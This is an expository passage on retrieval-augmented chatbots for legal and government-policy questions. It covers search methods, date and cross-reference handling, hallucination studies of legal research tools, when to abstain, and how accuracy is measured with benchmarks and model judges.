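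The evidence for merging keyword and embedding search on legal text is mixed. *CLAIMGATE* (2026) describes a system that checks spoken claims about state traffic law. The system was 14 percentage points less accurate with keyword search alone, and merging the two was not significantly different from using embeddings alone. Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, found that adding keywords retrieved fewer passages from the wrong contract but also lowered precision and recall for the text itself. They kept embeddings alone.

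Weights based on a document's title had a larger effect in the Mexican state of Tlaxcala, whose portal has a chatbot covering 1,143 government procedures. In *Governed Sovereign RAG for Public Administration*, Cruz Degante (2026) tested the chatbot he had designed on 130 questions that its catalogue could answer, adding one component at a time.

| Search method | Right procedure first | Right procedure in top five |
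|---|---|---|
| Keywords and embeddings, merged | 36.2% | 55.4% |
| Plus weights for title and demand | 83.8% | 89.2% |
| Plus cross-encoder and clarifying questions | 84.6% | 88.5% |
| Plus question expansion by a small model | 87.7% | 90.0% |

Embeddings alone scored 23.1%, but that set-up wrongly declined 98 of the 130 questions, so the score is a poor measure of how well embeddings rank procedures. The jump in the second row comes mostly from title matching. Rank fusion adds 0.033 for a procedure that tops both lists, while a title match can add up to 0.25. Title matching works because people roughly know the procedures' names, and it would help less with a clause deep in a statute. It also increased the number of questions about things outside the catalogue that got a specific but wrong procedure, from 41 to 49 out of 70. The cross-encoder stage, which could also decline or ask for clarification,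 cut this number to 8 while barely changing the order of the right answers.

The demand weight favours procedures that many people look up, which could push rarely needed ones down the list. Cruz Degante kept the weight small and applied it only when the title also matched. On 30 questions about procedures with no recorded visits, the weighted search ranked the right procedure first every time.

GOV.UK Chat searches by embeddings and then reorders the results using a weight for each type of document. The Government Digital Service set these weights after reviewing every document type on the site. It has also experimented with hybrid search and cross-encoder re-ranking, but its account gives no results for either, and it is still working on retrieval. The weights can rank a guide above a news story but can't separate two editions of the same guide, so the chatbot depends on its update process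 to delete the old one.

### Why similar meaning is a poor test of legal relevance

Embeddings measure whether two texts are about the same thing, but whether a rule applies depends on who issued it, when it was in force and how other provisions affect it. In *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, Hudson de Martim (2026), of Brazil's Federal Senate, argues that better embeddings can't solve this problem. One reason is that similarity is symmetric, while one provision can depend on another without the reverse being true. For example, item VI(b) of Article 150 of Brazil's constitution names only "religious entities and temples of any cult" and their charities. The ban on taxing them is in the clauses above. The item is highly similar to a question about church taxes but states no rule on its own.

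De Martim offers no experiments, but other teams have measured several of the failures he describes. The easiest to see comes from documents that share wording. Reuter and colleagues searched 362 non-disclosure agreements, which are nearly identical apart from names and dates, and over 95% of the passages retrieved came from the wrong agreement. When they asked about a company called Evelozcity, the top result was the heading of another firm's contract. Adding a summary of about 150 characters to every passage, so that each one named its parties, roughly halved the error across four sets of legal documents. Longer summaries written to two lawyers' specifications did no better.

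These were contracts, but legislatures also copy one another, and searches for court decisions fail in a similar way. In *BriefMe* (2025), a lawyer on the research team reviewed 40 searches in which no system had found the case that a legal brief cited. The top five results were all on the right topic for keyword search in 15 of the 40 and for ColBERT in 17, so they would have looked plausible to a user. In a collection that covers several jurisdictions, this probably hurts people in small ones most, since a larger neighbour with similar laws and more published guidance can fill the top results.

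Superseded versions are even harder to separate, because they differ by only a few words. De Martim gives the example of asking whether Brazil's constitution included a right to housing in 1999. The current text matches the question closely, but an amendment added that right only in 2000. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) tested this problem on 355 dated versions of five British Acts of Parliament. Ordinary embedding search led to correct answers to 21–26% of the 547 questions, depending on the model. A system that first worked out which version the question meant scored 68–75%. Four of the six question types depended on the version, so the gap would be smaller with ordinary users.

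Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, applied a strict date filter to German statutes. Their program extracts the date of the events from the question, discards every version of the statutes not in force then, and retrieves six passages by cosine similarity. One question concerned a tenant who, in February 2025, objected by email to an eviction. The objection was valid because the law had stopped requiring signed writing that January. On 115 questions about changes like this, made after the models' training had ended, the filtered system reached the right outcome in 83% of cases with one model and 87% with the other. Without documents, the models were right in 40% and 24% of cases, and with web search in 47% and 63%. In a test on a subset of the questions, removing the filter substantially reduced accuracy. Every question included a date, but people often leave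 dates out.

Filtering passages by date can miss changes in how courts interpret a text. Brazil's clause on the presumption of innocence has kept the same wording since 1988, but Brazilian courts have reversed themselves several times on whether a person can be jailed before their last appeal. A date filter would return the correct clause without its current interpretation, unless the collection also linked the clause to the court decisions.

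Conditions that exclude something fail for a different reason. One of Mathur and colleagues' test questions was how organisations "other than" major governmental bodies had used pilot programmes. The first three passages retrieved all came from a US presidential executive order. The words "major governmental bodies" make the question match text about government, and "other than" does little to prevent this. If a model first recognises the exclusion, a program can apply it as a filter on the document's issuer.

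Retrievers do poorly on questions that need several documents because they score each passage separately. When a question named both the Duplicative Grant Consolidation Act and an Arizona bill, the top result was a Utah bill that the question hadn't mentioned. Even when the ranking is good, all k retrieved passages can come from one document, leaving nothing to compare it with. The usual remedy is to split the question and run a separate search for each document.

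### Searching in rounds

Splitting a question works when the question mentions everything the system must look up, but often the first results show what else to search for. For example, the childcare question depends on "adjusted net income", a term that the childcare page uses but another page defines. In a system that searches in rounds, the model reads the childcare page, identifies the missing definition and writes a new query, which finds the tax page. The model can then answer or search again, up to a limit the operator sets.

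Some systems rewrite the question before the first search. *LegalMALR* (2026) describes a system for Chinese statutes that produces several versions of a question, searches with each and has a language model re-rank the results. It does this because people leave out legal terms and may ask about several issues at once, each under a different statute. Tlaxcala's chatbot expands a question only if its first search finds weak matches. This moved the right procedure into first place for four more of the 130 questions. But the expansion runs on a server without graphics processors, and Cruz Degante blames the expansion for long waits when the chatbot declined or asked for clarification. The median wait in those cases was 6.4 seconds, compared with under half a second for direct answers.

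Prior and colleagues also tried a method with no similarity scores, in which the model reads a statute's table of contents and picks sections from it. On recently amended law, this did about as well as embeddings with the same date filter.

Each extra round requires another search and another call to the model, and a misleading first result can misdirect the next query. Stuhlmann and colleagues point out that a model that explores more documents still sees conflicting versions of them. Extra rounds therefore work best when combined with a filter.

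### Following cross-references

Legal provisions often refer to others they depend on, and a program can record those links in advance as a graph, with provisions as points and relationships as lines between them. *ViHERMES* (2026) describes such a graph for Vietnamese healthcare regulations, with separate link types for "amends", "replaces", "supplements" and "refers to". *BifrostRAG* (2025) covers American workplace safety rules and uses a language model to find the references because their wording varies. When a user asks a question, the retriever finds a few passages by similarity, and the program follows their links to fetch the rest.

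Siddig, Tugeev and Georges (2026), in *Verifiable Retrieval for Legal Reasoning through Structure-driven Knowledge Graph*, measured how much following cross-references between provisions improves search. Their graph covers 58 German legal codes and about 22,000 cross-references. For 12,037 decisions of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, they searched with the facts of the case and checked how many of the provisions the court had cited were found. When each passage was a single sentence of law, following cross-references found about 5% more of them than plain search. However, it also added words to the prompt, and it found fewer provisions per word than plain search.

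Fetching the whole section around a matching subsection found over 50% more relevant passages, but increased the average passage from 71 words to 415, so it found far fewer per word retrieved. Someone whose case depends on an exception in the same section might still need the longer text, and current models can easily read 415 words. The test only included links within a single code, so it left out dependencies between laws, which are the hardest for similarity search to find.

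Another way to use cross-references is to add context to each passage before computing its embedding. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a model read the whole document and write a note of 50–100 tokens explaining where the passage fits. The system then uses the note and passage together for both embedding and keyword search. In Anthropic's tests on code, fiction and scientific papers, this cut failures to find the right passage in the top 20 results by 49%, or by 67% with re-ranking.

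In *CRAwLeR*, Jalocha and Michelsen (2026) tested Anthropic's method on Danish and Polish law, with questions that a retriever could answer only by resolving a cross-reference. In one example, a clause provides for reimbursing police costs "in the cases referred in paragraph 4(1)", and a reader needs paragraph 4(1) to learn that the cases involve an officer who failed training through their own fault. The best Recall@10 was 55% for the Danish questions and 59% for the Polish. Jalocha and Michelsen made the questions hard on purpose by discarding those that ordinary search could answer, and about a fifth of the ones they checked by hand were flawed. They traced most of the remaining failures to the model that writes the notes, which didn't always explain the reference.

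Graphs and notes both need upkeep. If one provision changes, the operator may have to rewrite the notes on every passage that refers to it. The processing required varies widely by design. In Stuhlmann and colleagues' tests on software manuals, a general-purpose graph used 135,000 to 175,000 tokens for each new version of a document, while their own version-based graph used under 6,000. For finding the right version, a plain metadata filter did almost as well as the version-based graph, with 85.5% of answers correct compared with 86.1%. The graph was better for questions about when something changed. Neither version alone contains the answer to such a question, so the program compares versions in advance and stores each change as a separate entry. With those entries, the score rose to 94.4%.

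A graph can also record that a document is missing. If a Vietnamese regulation refers to a document that the collection lacks, the *ViHERMES* system creates an empty placeholder and fills it when the document is added. Similarity search doesn't record such gaps, and returns the nearest passages in the collection, however far they are from the question.

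## Writing an answer, or declining to

After the search, the model has to answer the question using only the few passages found. Suppose the filtered search for the tenant in Eastmark returned the three-month notice rule, the exception for lodgers and the page on challenging an increase. The program puts these into the prompt with its instructions and the tenant's question.

### What goes into the prompt

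Each passage goes into the prompt with its labels. The notice rule, for example, might look like this:

- Identifier: 1
- Page: Rent increases in Eastmark, updated January 2026
- Headings: Renting a home; Rent increases; How much notice
- Text: "The notice period for an increase under section 11 is three months."

The Government Digital Service (GDS) does much the same for GOV.UK Chat. It sends each passage as JSON, a plain-text format of labelled fields, along with the page's description and the headings above the passage. The instructions limit the model to GOV.UK guidance and tell it to write in the site's style and work through the question in steps before answering.

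The model also returns its reply in labelled fields, so a program can separate the passage identifiers from the text that the user reads and build the links itself. GDS says its work on the prompt improved accuracy and got the model to cite the pages it uses and avoid inventing web addresses. Whether a linked page supports the sentence beside it still depends on the model.

GOV.UK Chat screens questions before the model answers, partly to block misuse, and checks each reply before the user sees it. The most thorough check on a reply splits it into single claims and has a model look for support for each one in the passages. This would catch "two months" if no passage contained it. But it adds at least one model call per answer, and it can't detect a condition the answer leaves out, because every claim in the answer still has support.

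Ordinary code can check some claims with less computation. In Tlaxcala, a small model writes about a tenth of the chatbot's replies. A program checks that every sum of money in them appears in the official record, and if one doesn't, the user gets a fixed template instead. Cruz Degante inserted 40 invented figures, and the program caught them all. Reviewers also found no invented amounts in 40 replies to real users, though with a sample that small the true rate could be as high as 8.8%. The program checks only that the number occurs somewhere in the record, so it would pass an answer that gave the renewal fee as the price of a first licence.

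### How answers go wrong

Suppose the passages on the Winter Heating Supplement give the rule and the rates but no closing date for claims. The model was trained on many benefit pages with closing dates, so it can write "claims close on 31 March" as fluently as the sentences that have a source. Telling it to use only the passages doesn't always prevent this, but better passages make it rarer. In the test on Kansas food pantries by Hasan and colleagues, 16 models recommended a pantry that was not in the directory on an average of 10.5% of questions with text search alone, and 2.1% when the program first filtered by location and opening hours. Some of those pantries may exist, but nobody had verified them.

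A model can also treat passages on the right subject as if they contained the answer. Some American states are allowed to recover overpaid food stamps by deducting the money from a person's unemployment benefit. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, asked the AI survey tool of Westlaw, a legal research service, which states had this power. It named 21 states that were not on the US Department of Labor's official list, and it was wrong about 20 of them. Some of the laws it relied on allowed deductions from benefits only for other purposes, such as paying child support or recovering overpaid unemployment benefit.

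A model can draw the wrong conclusion even when the right text is in its prompt. Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool, answered one question by describing a Missouri law that made sleeping on state-owned land a misdemeanour. It cited the court decision that had struck the law down. The decision describes the law before rejecting it, and the answer included only the description. A chatbot can make the same mistake when a page of official guidance sets out the old rule before the new one.

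A user may also ask a question that assumes something false. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, give the example of asking how the GDPR requires organisations to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but many of the systems they tested explained how to comply. A legal expert wrote 26 further GDPR questions with a false premise. All six systems that answered them made unsupported claims more often than on general questions. For one system that used OpenAI's GPT-5, the share of answers containing such claims rose from 16% to 31%. On Luxembourg's civil code, the results were mixed.

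Commercial legal tools did better on this in an earlier study, and often corrected the user. But lawyers wrote most of the questions in such tests. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that a model may well adopt the mistaken legal premises of people who have no lawyer, and calls this the most concerning outcome. For example, a tenant who wrongly believes a verbal agreement has no legal force may ask only how quickly they have to leave.

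Omitting a condition is harder to notice. Under the rules on the childcare page, neither parent may have an adjusted net income above £100,000. If the model shortens the page to "working parents can get 30 free hours", the page supports every word, but the reply misleads a parent on £101,000. An answer can also include a condition and fail to apply it. When Afane and colleagues asked how states calculate weekly benefit, one system replied that Michigan "uses a weekly wage method", although the same reply quoted the law limiting that method to benefit years beginning before October 2000.

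The last failure is citing a real page that doesn't support the claim. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) quotes an American public defender who read the cases cited by Westlaw's and LexisNexis's AI tools. The defender found that the tools write reasonable-sounding text but often cite cases "that do not stand for the principles" in question. Invented citations are easier to catch, because the case can't be found, but they persist too. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a study in which the rate of invented citations did not consistently fall across eight generations of ChatGPT models.

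A page can contain a claim and still be the wrong authority for it. For example, Eastmark's 2025 guidance supports the answer "one month" word for word. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes judging each important claim by whether its source supports it for the relevant place, date and type of proceeding.

### What tests of legal research tools found

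Companies that sell legal research tools were among the first to advertise retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) as a cure for hallucination. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested that promise on Lexis+ AI and on two tools from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. One of the Thomson Reuters tools, Ask Practical Law AI, searches only articles by the company's own lawyers, while the other searches cases and statutes.

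The researchers wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before running them, so they couldn't pick only those that made the tools look bad. People with legal training scored every answer by hand between March and June 2024. An answer counted as accurate if it was correct and its sources supported it. It counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claims, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no sources. A fourth scorer independently scored 48 of the answers and agreed with the first verdict on 85% of them.

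| Tool, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated equally often overall, mainly because Ask Practical Law AI gave so few complete answers. Among complete answers, about 46% of Ask Practical Law AI's were hallucinated, compared with 21% for Lexis+ AI and 44% for Westlaw. A tool that often declines can therefore still be unreliable when it does answer.

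Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to include an error. Westlaw sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software was suppressing links to overruled decisions, which would remove citations from the claims that most needed checking.

These results are dated, because LexisNexis released a new version soon after the tests. The questions were also deliberately hard, so the rates don't estimate errors in everyday use. Later tests have used other questions and often other products, so they don't show a trend. In 2026 Afane and colleagues asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law. Westlaw's survey tool answered 58% correctly and Lexis+ AI's answered 64%, while answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%.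 On one set of 24 questions, half of Lexis+ AI's answers changed when the team asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty.

A research tool called STARA scored 83%. It attaches definitions, cross-references and parent clauses to each provision before a model judges whether the provision applies. Its score rose to 92% when the team found that 135 of its 181 apparent false positives were correct and that the Department of Labor's lawyers had missed those provisions. Some of the team had built STARA, and it was the only tool whose errors they checked in full. But in a sample of 47 apparent false positives from Westlaw, only 5 were correct, so a full check would probably have raised Westlaw's score much less.

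Das and colleagues tested eight combinations of retriever and model on the GDPR and Luxembourg's civil code. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported claim, and most of those contained only one. With keyword search and GPT-5, only 1.5% of the claims about the GDPR were unsupported, but answers averaged 18 claims, and 20% of answers contained at least one unsupported claim. If errors were independent across claims, the expected share would be 1 − 0.985¹⁸, or 24%. Shorter answers would reduce this risk but leave out more conditions.

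The most favourable result comes from Vals AI, a benchmarking company, which put 200 American legal research questions to three legal tools and ChatGPT in 2025. According to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), the tools were more accurate than lawyers. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part (see also Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*), so the test does not show how much the products from 2024 have improved.

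### When the passages don't contain the answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates errors caused by poor passages from errors the model makes with good ones. It defines passages as sufficient if some plausible answer to the question follows from them. A person or a model can judge this without knowing the true answer. Passages are insufficient if they are incomplete, inconclusive, or contradict each other with no way to tell which applies.

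A passage can be on the right topic without containing the answer. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which laboratory's room 404 supposedly gave the "page not found" error its name. A passage that explains what causes the error is highly relevant but doesn't name the laboratory.

Joren and colleagues applied the definition at scale by having Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro label whether the passages supplied with each question were sufficient to answer it. Its labels matched human ones for 93% of 115 difficult examples. The researchers then gave several models general-knowledge questions with passages and, for each question, recorded whether the model answered correctly, answered wrongly or abstained.

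Supplying passages made the models abstain less often. The abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 84.1% to 52% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and only from 34.4% to 31.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The models gave more correct answers overall, but also more wrong ones. Google's small Gemma model answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no passages and 66.1% with insufficient ones. The paper suggests that any supplied text may make a model more confident.

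Newer models have replaced all of these, and a policy chatbot has a stricter prompt, so the rates won't apply to it. The weakness is still relevant, because a retriever returns passages even when none fits the question.

Refusing whenever the passages are insufficient would lose many correct answers. Models still answered 35–62% of such questions correctly, partly from training and partly by combining what they remembered with a fragment in the passages. Joren and colleagues therefore trained a simple formula to predict wrong answers from the sufficiency label and the model's own estimate of its chance of being right. The chatbot declines to answer when the predicted risk of error passes a cut-off set by the operator. At the same number of questions answered, this raised accuracy by up to 10 percentage points compared with using the model's estimate alone, though on some datasets it made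 no difference. Training models to write "I don't know" worked less well, because they still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

For policy questions, passages can meet the definition of sufficient and still be wrong. If the only passage is Eastmark's 2025 guidance, "one month" follows from it, so the check passes. It also passes if the retriever returns the rule on the Winter Heating Supplement without the care home exception. The system therefore still needs filters on date and place, and links from each rule to its exceptions.

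Checking for missing information can help a chatbot decide whether to search again. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product that compares the passages and a draft answer with the question, lists what is missing and writes a new search for it. In Google's own test, the product correctly answered 90.1% of 824 multi-step questions. However, searching again cannot find a rule that the collection lacks.

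### Alternatives to a full answer

When a chatbot has too little evidence, it can abstain, answer in part, ask the user a question or pass the query to a person. Abstaining is the simplest option, and it was the Icelandic archive's usual response when its articles didn't contain enough information. An abstention is more helpful if it explains what is missing and where else to look.

GOV.UK Chat's question router is a model that chooses a response strategy based on what the user seems to want, rather than following a fixed decision tree. If a user asks for advice, which the chatbot doesn't give, it suggests another way forward. If it can answer only part of a question, it does so and points to the most relevant guidance. For example, a tenant who asks whether a rent notice was valid and how to claim compensation might get an answer to just the first question. This is safe only if the reply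 makes clear that the second is unanswered. GDS would rather the chatbot acknowledge such a limit, or not answer, than mislead the user.

GDS also expects routing to help users ask clearer questions, but its account doesn't describe the chatbot asking for missing facts, such as a child's age. Tlaxcala's chatbot, by contrast, asks for limited clarification when two procedures match a question almost equally well, by showing a menu of candidates with the agency and cost of each.

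Cruz Degante compared the full system with a simpler version that had one cut-off and no menu. The simpler version wrongly refused 38 of 130 questions that the catalogue could answer, and the full system refused 4. But menus add a step for users, and 16 of the 30 people who saw one in an eight-week period left without choosing. The other 14 all reached a procedure.

If the same share of people abandoned the menus in the 200-question test, the full system would resolve 70.9% of questions, fewer than the 76.5% that the simple cut-off resolved in one reply. Counting menus that listed the right procedure first as resolved raises the full system's figure to 88.4%. The logs don't show whether the people who left had found what they needed or had given up, so it is unclear which of the full system's two figures is fairer.

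Handing the user over to a person is the most expensive option, but it can be as simple as giving a phone number. Tlaxcala keeps a separate directory of 924 offices, so it can give a number for every procedure in its catalogue. A transfer to staff works better if they also receive the conversation, so that the user doesn't have to start again.

### How sure the chatbot should be

Choosing between answering and abstaining means weighing a right answer against a wrong one. Suppose a right answer is worth b to the user, a wrong one costs c, and abstaining is worth 0. If the chance of being right is p, the expected value of answering is

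p × b − (1 − p) × c

This is above 0 when p × (b + c) is greater than c, so the chatbot should answer only if

p > c / (b + c)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold for answering is a 50% chance of being right. If it does nine times as much harm, the threshold is 90%.

The cost c varies between users, even for the same question. For example, three users might ask about the deadline for appealing against a benefit decision, where the operator has set a 90% threshold for everybody. The table shows the expected value of an answer for each user, in units of b.

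| User | Cost of a wrong answer | User's own threshold | Answer 85% likely to be right | Answer 92% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker who checks the page | 1 | 50% | +0.70 | +0.84 |
| Claimant with savings | 3 | 75% | +0.40 | +0.68 |
| Claimant without savings | 19 | 95% | −2.00 | −0.60 |

The chatbot declines to give the 85% answer, though it would have helped the caseworker and the claimant with savings. It gives the 92% answer, which on average harms the claimant without savings. Raising or lowering the threshold helps some of them at the expense of others.

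Abstaining isn't always worth 0 either. If it is worth a, the condition becomes p > (a + c) / (b + c). Someone who can easily ask an adviser might value an abstention at half of b, and if c is nine times b, their threshold rises to 95%. With the same c, someone who has nobody to ask and will probably miss the deadline without an answer might be worse off by 2b if the chatbot abstains, and their threshold falls to 70%. People with little money may be harmed more by a wrong answer, which raises the threshold, and may also have no one else to ask, which lowers it.

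The chatbot doesn't know any of this about the user, and asking about savings before every answer would be intrusive. The operator can more easily vary the threshold by subject, setting it higher for appeal deadlines than for office opening hours. The threshold can be lower for staff tools than for public ones if staff actually check the answers. It should also account for the harm wrong answers do to people outside the conversation, as when New York's MyCity chatbot told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips.

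The formula also needs a value for p, and a chatbot's raw scores can't be used as p. A re-ranker's score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance of being right. Cruz Degante notes that Tlaxcala's scores are uncalibrated, and set the cut-offs by trying them on 60 pilot questions. A better method is to have people mark several hundred real answers as right or wrong, group the answers by the chatbot's score, and calculate what share of each group was right. The operator has to repeat this whenever the model or the document collection changes.

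### Rules written as code

Some policy questions have answers that a program can calculate. In an approach called rules as code, a government publishes an official version of a rule that computers can run, alongside the text. For the English childcare offer, the program would ask for the child's age, each parent's expected earnings and each parent's adjusted net income, then test every condition, including the exceptions. The same facts always give the same result, the program can't skip a condition, and it can show which condition the family didn't meet. A language model can still collect the facts in conversation and explain the result.

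Tlaxcala's chatbot uses a simpler form of this idea. For 89% of interactions it fills in a fixed template from the official record, and no model writes any of the text. That works for fees, documents and addresses, which are the same for everyone.

A calculation depends on the facts people enter. A parent who types in a salary when the program wants adjusted net income will get a wrong result that looks exact. Code also can't settle conditions that an official has to judge, such as whether someone had "good cause" for missing an appointment, and it handles only the questions its authors planned for. When a rule changes, someone has to rewrite the code. A state official quoted in Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes updating the old systems as "a scramble".

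Language models could speed up translating policy into code. Digital Government Hub's report covers four experiments, run in 2024 and early 2025, with the rules for food stamps and Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Chatbots answering from training or the web did worst on completeness when asked for all the eligibility conditions at once, scoring 2.0 out of 5, compared with 3.1 when asked about one condition at a time. Two people who were not experts in the states' policies gave the scores. With official documents and detailed prompts, a model could extract simple rules and help write code, but complex logic still needed outside knowledge and human review.

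The models in those experiments, such as GPT-4o, are now several generations old, and current ones may need less help. The code still needs review, because a mistake in it gives the wrong result to everyone whose case it affects. Reviewers can find such a mistake before any claimant uses the code by running it on cases with known outcomes, such as parents just above and just below the income limit.

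## Measuring accuracy

A childcare calculator is simple to test because each invented family either qualifies or doesn't. A chatbot's answer is harder to score because it can give the right number of hours but the wrong income limit, and fail to mention that Scotland has its own scheme. Testers have to decide whether such an answer counts as accurate, so two published accuracy figures may not measure the same thing.

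### What a marker checks

The Government Digital Service (GDS) judges changes to GOV.UK Chat on six criteria: groundedness, relevance and answer rate, factual accuracy, factual completeness, reliability and reputational safety. It aims for each change to improve at least one of these without making another worse. In automated tests, a second model scores answers against prepared "ideal answers". Content designers and subject experts, some of them from other departments, also mark real conversations. Once the chatbot is live, software flags doubtful answers for a person to review.

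The Eastmark tenant's case shows why one criterion isn't enough. In November 2026, a full answer contains two facts: the landlord must give three months' notice, and the rule doesn't cover lodgers who share a kitchen with the landlord. Suppose a marker scores six possible replies.

| Reply | Grounded in the passages? | Correct? | Facts included |
|---|---|---|---|
| "One month", from Eastmark's 2025 page | Yes | No | 0 of 2 |
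| "Two months", from Westmark's 2026 page | Yes | No | 0 of 2 |
| "Three months", from Eastmark's 2026 page | Yes | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| "Three months, unless you are a lodger who shares a kitchen with the landlord", from Eastmark's 2026 pages | Yes | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| "Three months", from training, when the prompt held only Westmark's page | No | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| "I can't find the notice period" | – | – | – |

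The first two replies get full marks for groundedness but would still mislead the tenant. A groundedness check compares the reply only with the supplied passages, so it can't detect that a page is out of date or concerns another province. It costs less than a correctness check because it needs no expert or up-to-date reference answer, so software can run it on every live reply.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading general chatbots every day for ten weeks, and its staff marked repeated replies to 22 of the questions by hand. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that the chatbots sometimes gave outdated information as current, and that several gave the rules of one UK nation as if they applied everywhere. These chatbots don't answer from a fixed collection of documents, so the results don't show how often a policy-document chatbot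 would make the same mistakes. The daily repetition is worth copying because a test that asks each question once can't show whether the answers change from day to day.

Testers have to report accuracy together with the answer rate, which is the share of answerable questions that get an answer, because a chatbot can raise its accuracy by declining difficult questions. They also need questions that the chatbot should decline. For the Portuguese public services chatbot, Branco and colleagues wrote 125 questions with an answer on the government portal, 12 on other subjects (such as a recipe for codfish) and 9 that sound like questions about public services but have no answer there. One of the 9 asks how to book a vet for a pet through the national health service.

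### Counting claims

If testers mark a whole answer right or wrong, an answer with one wrong claim out of eighteen gets the same mark as an answer with all eighteen wrong. Many testers therefore split each answer into single claims, usually with a model, and mark each claim. Precision is the share of the answer's claims that are right, and recall is the share of the facts in a reference answer that the chatbot's answer includes. GOV.UK Chat's automated tests measure both, according to DSIT.

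One formula that combines them comes from CitizenQuery-UK, a set of test questions about British government services. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, describe how they built it, in a project of the Open Data Institute, a London research organisation. Their measure is F1@K:

Precision = S / N

Recall@K = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × Precision × Recall@K / (Precision + Recall@K)

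In F1@K, K is the number of facts in the reference answer, N is the number of claims in the chatbot's answer, and S is the number of those claims that the reference supports. Suppose the reference has 10 facts and the chatbot makes 20 claims, 9 of them supported. Precision is 9/20, or 0.45, and recall is 9/10, or 0.9. F1@K is their harmonic mean, 0.81 / 1.35, or 0.6. If the chatbot had made only the 9 supported claims, precision would have been 1 and F1@K about 0.95.

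The 11 extra claims lower the chatbot's score by 0.35 even if they are all true. F1@K therefore measures how closely an answer matches a short official one, which is reasonable for a benefits question but isn't the same as measuring whether the answer is true. The formula also counts how many claims are supported, not how many reference facts they cover. An answer that stated one correct fact in ten ways could score 1 against a reference of ten facts, unless the splitting step merged the repeats. Majithia and colleagues chose F1@K partly to prevent that kind of padding, and their human checkers rarely found overlapping claims.

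### CitizenQuery-UK and models without documents

CitizenQuery-UK has 22,066 questions, each with a reference answer. Majithia and colleagues had a model write them from 2,781 pages of gov.uk and imitate the way people phrase questions on forums such as Reddit. Three people checked a sample of 100. The team tested seven models on the first 7,355 questions and four OpenAI models on a sample of 500.

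The 11 models answered without searching or receiving any documents, so the results are not error rates for GOV.UK Chat or any other system that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). They show what a person gets from a model alone, and most of the models tested now have successors.

Average F1@K ranged from 0.75 to 0.87, and median F1@K from 0.86 to 0.96. The averages were lower because a minority of answers were very poor. OpenAI's o3, for example, had a median of 0.96 and an average of 0.81. Its typical answer was close to the official one, but some were nearly worthless, and users can't tell which kind they have received.

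Ten of the 11 models declined fewer than 1% of the questions. The true rates may be lower, since the software that detects abstentions wrongly flagged about one valid answer in 150. It also counts a reply as an abstention if the model points out a mistaken assumption in the question without answering it, and that reply then drops out of the accuracy score.

The models' answers made, on average, between 5 and 17 more claims than the reference answers, which were only about 500 characters each. When the team added three sample answers to the prompt, six models wrote shorter replies, and five of them scored lower. An operator who simply asks a model to be brief may therefore lose correct claims as well as padding.

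Majithia and colleagues compared each reply with a reference answer rather than the web page because a gov.uk page covers many people's circumstances, and the judge would have to work out which conditions apply. But when a rate or threshold changes, the reference answer becomes wrong, and a model that gives the new figure loses marks. The team plans to update these answers regularly.

### When a model does the marking

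The CitizenQuery-UK tests used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to split the answers into claims and judge them. Llama was also one of the 11 models tested and came third on average, ahead of OpenAI's much larger ChatGPT 5.2. Majithia and colleagues warn that Llama may have favoured its own answers.

Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest average F1@K, 0.87, but the judge may have been too lenient with its answers, which made 16.6 more claims on average than the reference. Recall can't exceed 1, so that score requires an average precision of at least 0.77. At that precision, if a reference has ten facts and the answer makes 27 claims, the judge must have decided that those ten facts supported about 21 of the claims. Some of this is repetition, which the team noticed in the longest answers, and the rest is probably leniency. People who checked a sample of the judge's decisions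 found them close to their own, but the paper gives no agreement rate that would show whether the judge was too lenient.

A judge can also mark correct answers as wrong. *Building an Impact Assessment Assistant part 3* (2025), a developer's account of testing a chatbot that answers from supplied sources, describes frequent false negatives of this kind, which seemed to occur when the chatbot's answer and the reference answer differed in length.

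Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), a test on the US food stamp programme, SNAP, gives the clearest measurement of a judge's errors. Policy experts and Claude Opus 4.7, the model Vals AI chose as its judge, both marked 20 answers against 124 criteria. They agreed on 100 of the criteria, or 80.6%. In Magesh and colleagues' tests of legal research tools, two people agreed on 85% of answers, so the model wasn't far from human consistency.

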